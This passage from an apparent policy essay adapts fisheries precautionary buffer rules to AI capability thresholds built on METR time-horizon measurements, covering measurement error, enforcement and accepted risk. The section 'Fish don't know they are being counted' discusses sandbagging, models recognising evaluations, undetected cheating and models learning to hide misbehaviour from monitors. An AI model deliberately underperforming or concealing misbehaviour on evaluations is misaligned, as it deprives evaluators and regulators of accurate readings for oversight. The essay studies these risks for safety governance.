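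The small sigma probably understates the uncertainty. It covers only the growth of one benchmark index, whereas METR's overall estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, and that share alone would come to about 1.7, which is still above 1.54. Outsiders can't check most of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

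### Can anyone locate harm that hasn't happened?

ICES can look for the stock size at which recruitment fell in the past. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes at different time horizons, so an AI limit can't be estimated the same way. The 100-hour limit is made up, and a careful buffer around it could give people false confidence. If serious danger begins at 30 hours, a model at the 42-hour precautionary point is already well past it.

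Fisheries managers often have this problem too, and they set provisional limits anyway. AI evaluators can also reason from how the harm would happen. METR reasoned that AI could make research ten times faster only if people did less than a tenth of the work they do now. Checking and correcting AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require models reliable enough to work almost unchecked. Evaluators could look for that level of reliability, though this reasoning doesn't give them a limit in hours.

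An AI regulator could also treat the most capable model in wide use as the equivalent of Bloss, the smallest stock size on record. ICES uses Bloss as the precautionary point when a stock has varied little and shown no harm. The regulator would require extra safeguards for any model well beyond what people have already used without disaster. The weakness is that today's safeguards may be the reason nothing worse has happened, and a model with the same horizon but without those safeguards would be more dangerous.

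The buffer can also include uncertainty about the limit itself, as Prager and colleagues did for fishing rates. Suppose the right limit has a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of 100 hours, which corresponds to a sigma of about 0.7. Combining this with a measurement error of 0.53 gives a total sigma of 0.88, which lowers the precautionary point from 42 to 24 hours. The factor of two is a guess, but leaving it out would assume that the limit is exactly right.

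### Does the measurement follow the danger?

Biomass is directly connected to the harm in a fishery, while the link between a time horizon and an attack on a power grid is much looser. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear right answers, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Some evidence suggests that time horizons make models look more capable than they are. METR found that earlier models could finish hour-long programming tasks but still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*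 (2026), METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

An error in that direction would make the rule too strict, which costs money but is safe. The opposite error is also possible, because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a 50 per cent success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 30 minutes. METR's curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model should also complete about a fifth of 14-hour tasks. Retrying helps less than this suggests, because a model tends to either always succeed or always fail at a given task, but the 50 per cent horizon still understates what the model can do for a patient attacker.

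Risk also depends on who can use a model and what protects it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safe operating limit should take account of behaviour, society, governance and ethics as well as a capability threshold. A buffer rule would be difficult to apply to such a limit, because it is hard to see how anyone would estimate a sigma for ethics.

A rule could instead limit the risk itself. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold. But estimating that chance is harder than scoring a test, so the buffer would need to be much wider.

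A better approach is to use several measurements, each close to one kind of harm, much as fisheries managers set separate limits for different stocks. A cybersecurity limit could be based on tests of attacks against well-defended systems, and a biological limit on how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory. The time horizon would then matter most for AI that does long software research projects by itself, since that danger is closest to what it measures.

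### Fish don't know they are being counted

The buffer formula assumes that a measurement is as likely to be too high as too low. In New England, groundfish assessments were too optimistic for years, and the buffers didn't prevent overfishing. AI measurements could also be too optimistic, because a model, unlike a fish stock, may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

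If this halved the readings, a model measured at the 42-hour precautionary point would have a 37 per cent chance of being over the 100-hour limit, rather than 5 per cent. If the readings were a third of the true value, the chance would be 67 per cent.

METR looked for sandbagging in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found none. It examined them partly with an automated monitor that had caught 79 per cent of artificial examples in an earlier check. METR called its evidence weak and was less confident than it wanted to be. GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

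Other errors partly cancel out, because undetected cheating makes a model look more capable and faulty tasks make it look less capable. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out exactly, or the net error to stay the same from one model to the next.

AI evaluators have an advantage over fisheries scientists, who can't go back and measure a past stock again: they can retest an old model if the developer has kept it. METR (2026) did this for 14 models when it introduced a larger set of tasks, and the new time horizons were generally within the old intervals. A regulator could do the same with better tests and different teams, then use the ratios between old and new estimates to set the buffer, as ICES's 2008 group proposed for stocks. The buffer would then account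 for consistent bias as well as random error, but only if the later tests were good enough to reveal the bias.

The data are still limited. METR had horizons for 33 models, and it left out the other 19 partly because some were no longer available. The two sets of tasks also overlap, so estimates based on them can share errors, just as successive assessments of a stock do. Requiring developers to keep old models available for testing would be a cheap way to improve the estimate.

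### Can a developer go back?

US councils can accept a 40 per cent chance of overfishing because one bad year is usually reversible. But a model that turns out to be past the limit won't become less capable by itself. The developer can withdraw the model, but not from someone who has stolen a copy, and not at all if the developer has published it for anyone to download.

Some crossings may also speed up the next one. If a model makes AI research faster, its successor arrives sooner, and people have less time to check each model before it helps build the next. This is somewhat like an Allee effect, in which a stock is less able to recover once it falls below a certain size.

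The objection is weaker while the model is still on the developer's own computers. Crossing a capability limit is not a catastrophe, just as one year of overfishing is not a collapse. If evaluators find the problem before release, the company can restrict the model or switch it off. Whether a crossing can be reversed depends a lot on timing and security. METR points out that both of the dangers it studied could arise before a public release, so a company should measure a model before its own staff and systems use it widely. Protection against theft should be one of the first safeguards a developer builds.

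Measurements also lag behind AI progress. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. When it updated its list of horizons in May 2026, several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still had none. An old assessment can be good enough for a fishery whose fish live for decades, but if horizons double every four months, a six-month-old reading is too low by a factor of 2.8.

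### Who would make anyone obey?

ICES gave clear advice on mackerel, but governments set quotas that added up to far more than it advised. An AI rule would have less institutional support. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check compliance. AI companies mostly govern themselves. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged them to do so.

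The evaluators also depend on the companies. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block risk conclusions that relied on private information. METR says OpenAI didn't use its review to change any conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A US fishery council, by contrast, can't use commercial concerns to stop its scientists from publishing an overfishing limit.

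A published rule can be useful even when nobody enforces it. We know how far governments exceeded the mackerel advice because ICES published it as a number, and buyers could react when the fishery lost its certificate. If a developer published its limit, sigma and accepted probability, outsiders could redo the calculation and see when it should have acted. Anthropic has promised a report on how it is doing against its own policy, and the report would be more useful if it included those three numbers.

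Publicity is a weak substitute for law, though. The mackerel stock fell below its limit even though all the figures were public. The US, where the law makes the scientists' recommendation binding on the council, has a better record. For AI, an equivalent law would have to give the choice of sigma to people the developer doesn't pay, because a smaller sigma would be worth a great deal of money to the developer.

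### When the line falls below models already in use

With a sigma of 1.6, the starting line is 2.5 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, so developers would have been past the line for about a year. The precautionary point of 7 hours would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that calls for a halt on the day it takes effect is unlikely to be adopted. If it were adopted, the public body would immediately face pressure to raise the limit or find a smaller sigma.

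Newer models make it harder still. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If that means a 50 per cent horizon of about 40 hours, Astra is just under the example's 42-hour precautionary point, slightly past the 34-hour one and far past the other two. At that pace, horizons would reach 100 hours in less than five months. The full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

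An inconvenient answer is not necessarily a reason to reject the rule. If a model's horizon could be anywhere from 11 to 270 hours, nobody can say with much confidence that it is below 100. Fisheries managers face the same problem when a stock is badly measured, and they usually respond by reducing the catch and improving the survey.

The rule would also give developers a strong reason to pay for better measurement. Cutting sigma from 1.6 to 0.53 would raise the precautionary point from 7 to 42 hours, equal to about ten months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Much of the reduction in sigma could come from longer tasks and from test software that is harder to cheat.

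Evaluators could also use evidence beyond the three readings, as METR did. From other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models. Similarly, Memarzadeh and Boettiger's simulated manager judged each new measurement against its earlier beliefs. Suppose the trend had led evaluators to expect a horizon of 12 hours with a sigma of 0.5. The three readings have a geometric mean of 60 hours and a sigma of 1.6. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined estimate of 14 hours with a sigma of 0.48. The precautionary point would then be 46 hours and the starting line 16, and the model would pass because its estimate is below both.

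That result is reassuring only if the trend holds. The weighting gives almost no influence to the high readings because they are imprecise, and it would do the same if the model really had made a sudden jump. METR says it can't rule out such jumps, and they are among the main reasons to have a limit. A regulator could reasonably use the trend to decide how urgent a new test is, but should be slower to use it to justify skipping the test.

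### How large a chance to accept

Fisheries managers accept a lower chance of a worse harm, so there is no single figure to copy. US councils accept a chance of 40 per cent or more of a year of overfishing, while ICES accepts a 5 per cent chance of a stock falling below its limit.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, which otherwise happens with probability p. Taking the precaution is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, so the highest chance worth accepting is

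p = C ÷ H

That chance is 40 per cent if the harm is two and a half times as costly as the precaution, 5 per cent if it is 20 times as costly, and 0.1 per cent if it is 1,000 times as costly.

A 40 per cent chance of overshooting a limit could be acceptable when the developer can undo the overshoot. Suppose a company finds, a month after releasing a model, that the model is better at writing scam emails than tests had shown, and tightens its filters. Some people have lost money in the meantime, but a rule strict enough to prevent every such mistake would also have delayed many harmless models.

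The 5 per cent is the chance that a model is over the limit, which may be much higher than the chance of disaster. If one crossing in a hundred led to disaster, a model at the precautionary point would carry a risk of about one in 2,000. But "one in a hundred" is another guess, and for a harm that kills thousands of people, one in 2,000 per model may still be more than the public would accept.

Developers also release many models. If 20 of them each sat exactly at the precautionary point and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was over the limit would be 64 per cent. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, the body would have to accept a chance of only about 0.26 per cent for each model.

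| Accepted chance of being over 100 hours | Precautionary point, sigma 0.53 | Sigma 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87 hours | 67 hours |
| 5% | 42 hours | 7 hours |
| 1% | 29 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 19 hours | 43 minutes |

The choice of sigma hardly matters at a 40 per cent chance, but at 0.1 per cent the two precautionary points differ by a factor of more than 25. The stricter the body is, the more it relies on an accurate sigma and on the shape of the error curve far from the middle. Caddy and McGarvey found that their fishing targets began to depend on that shape at 5 per cent. Nobody can know from repeated measurements of 14 models how often errors occur that are large enough to be expected only once in a thousand readings.

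So the formula is most trustworthy for mild, reversible harms, which need only a small buffer under it. For a catastrophe, a body could publish the calculation, but it shouldn't treat a reading just under a 0.1 per cent line as proof of safety. It would do better to require safeguards that work even if the measurement is badly wrong, such as strong protection against theft and the ability to shut a model down quickly.
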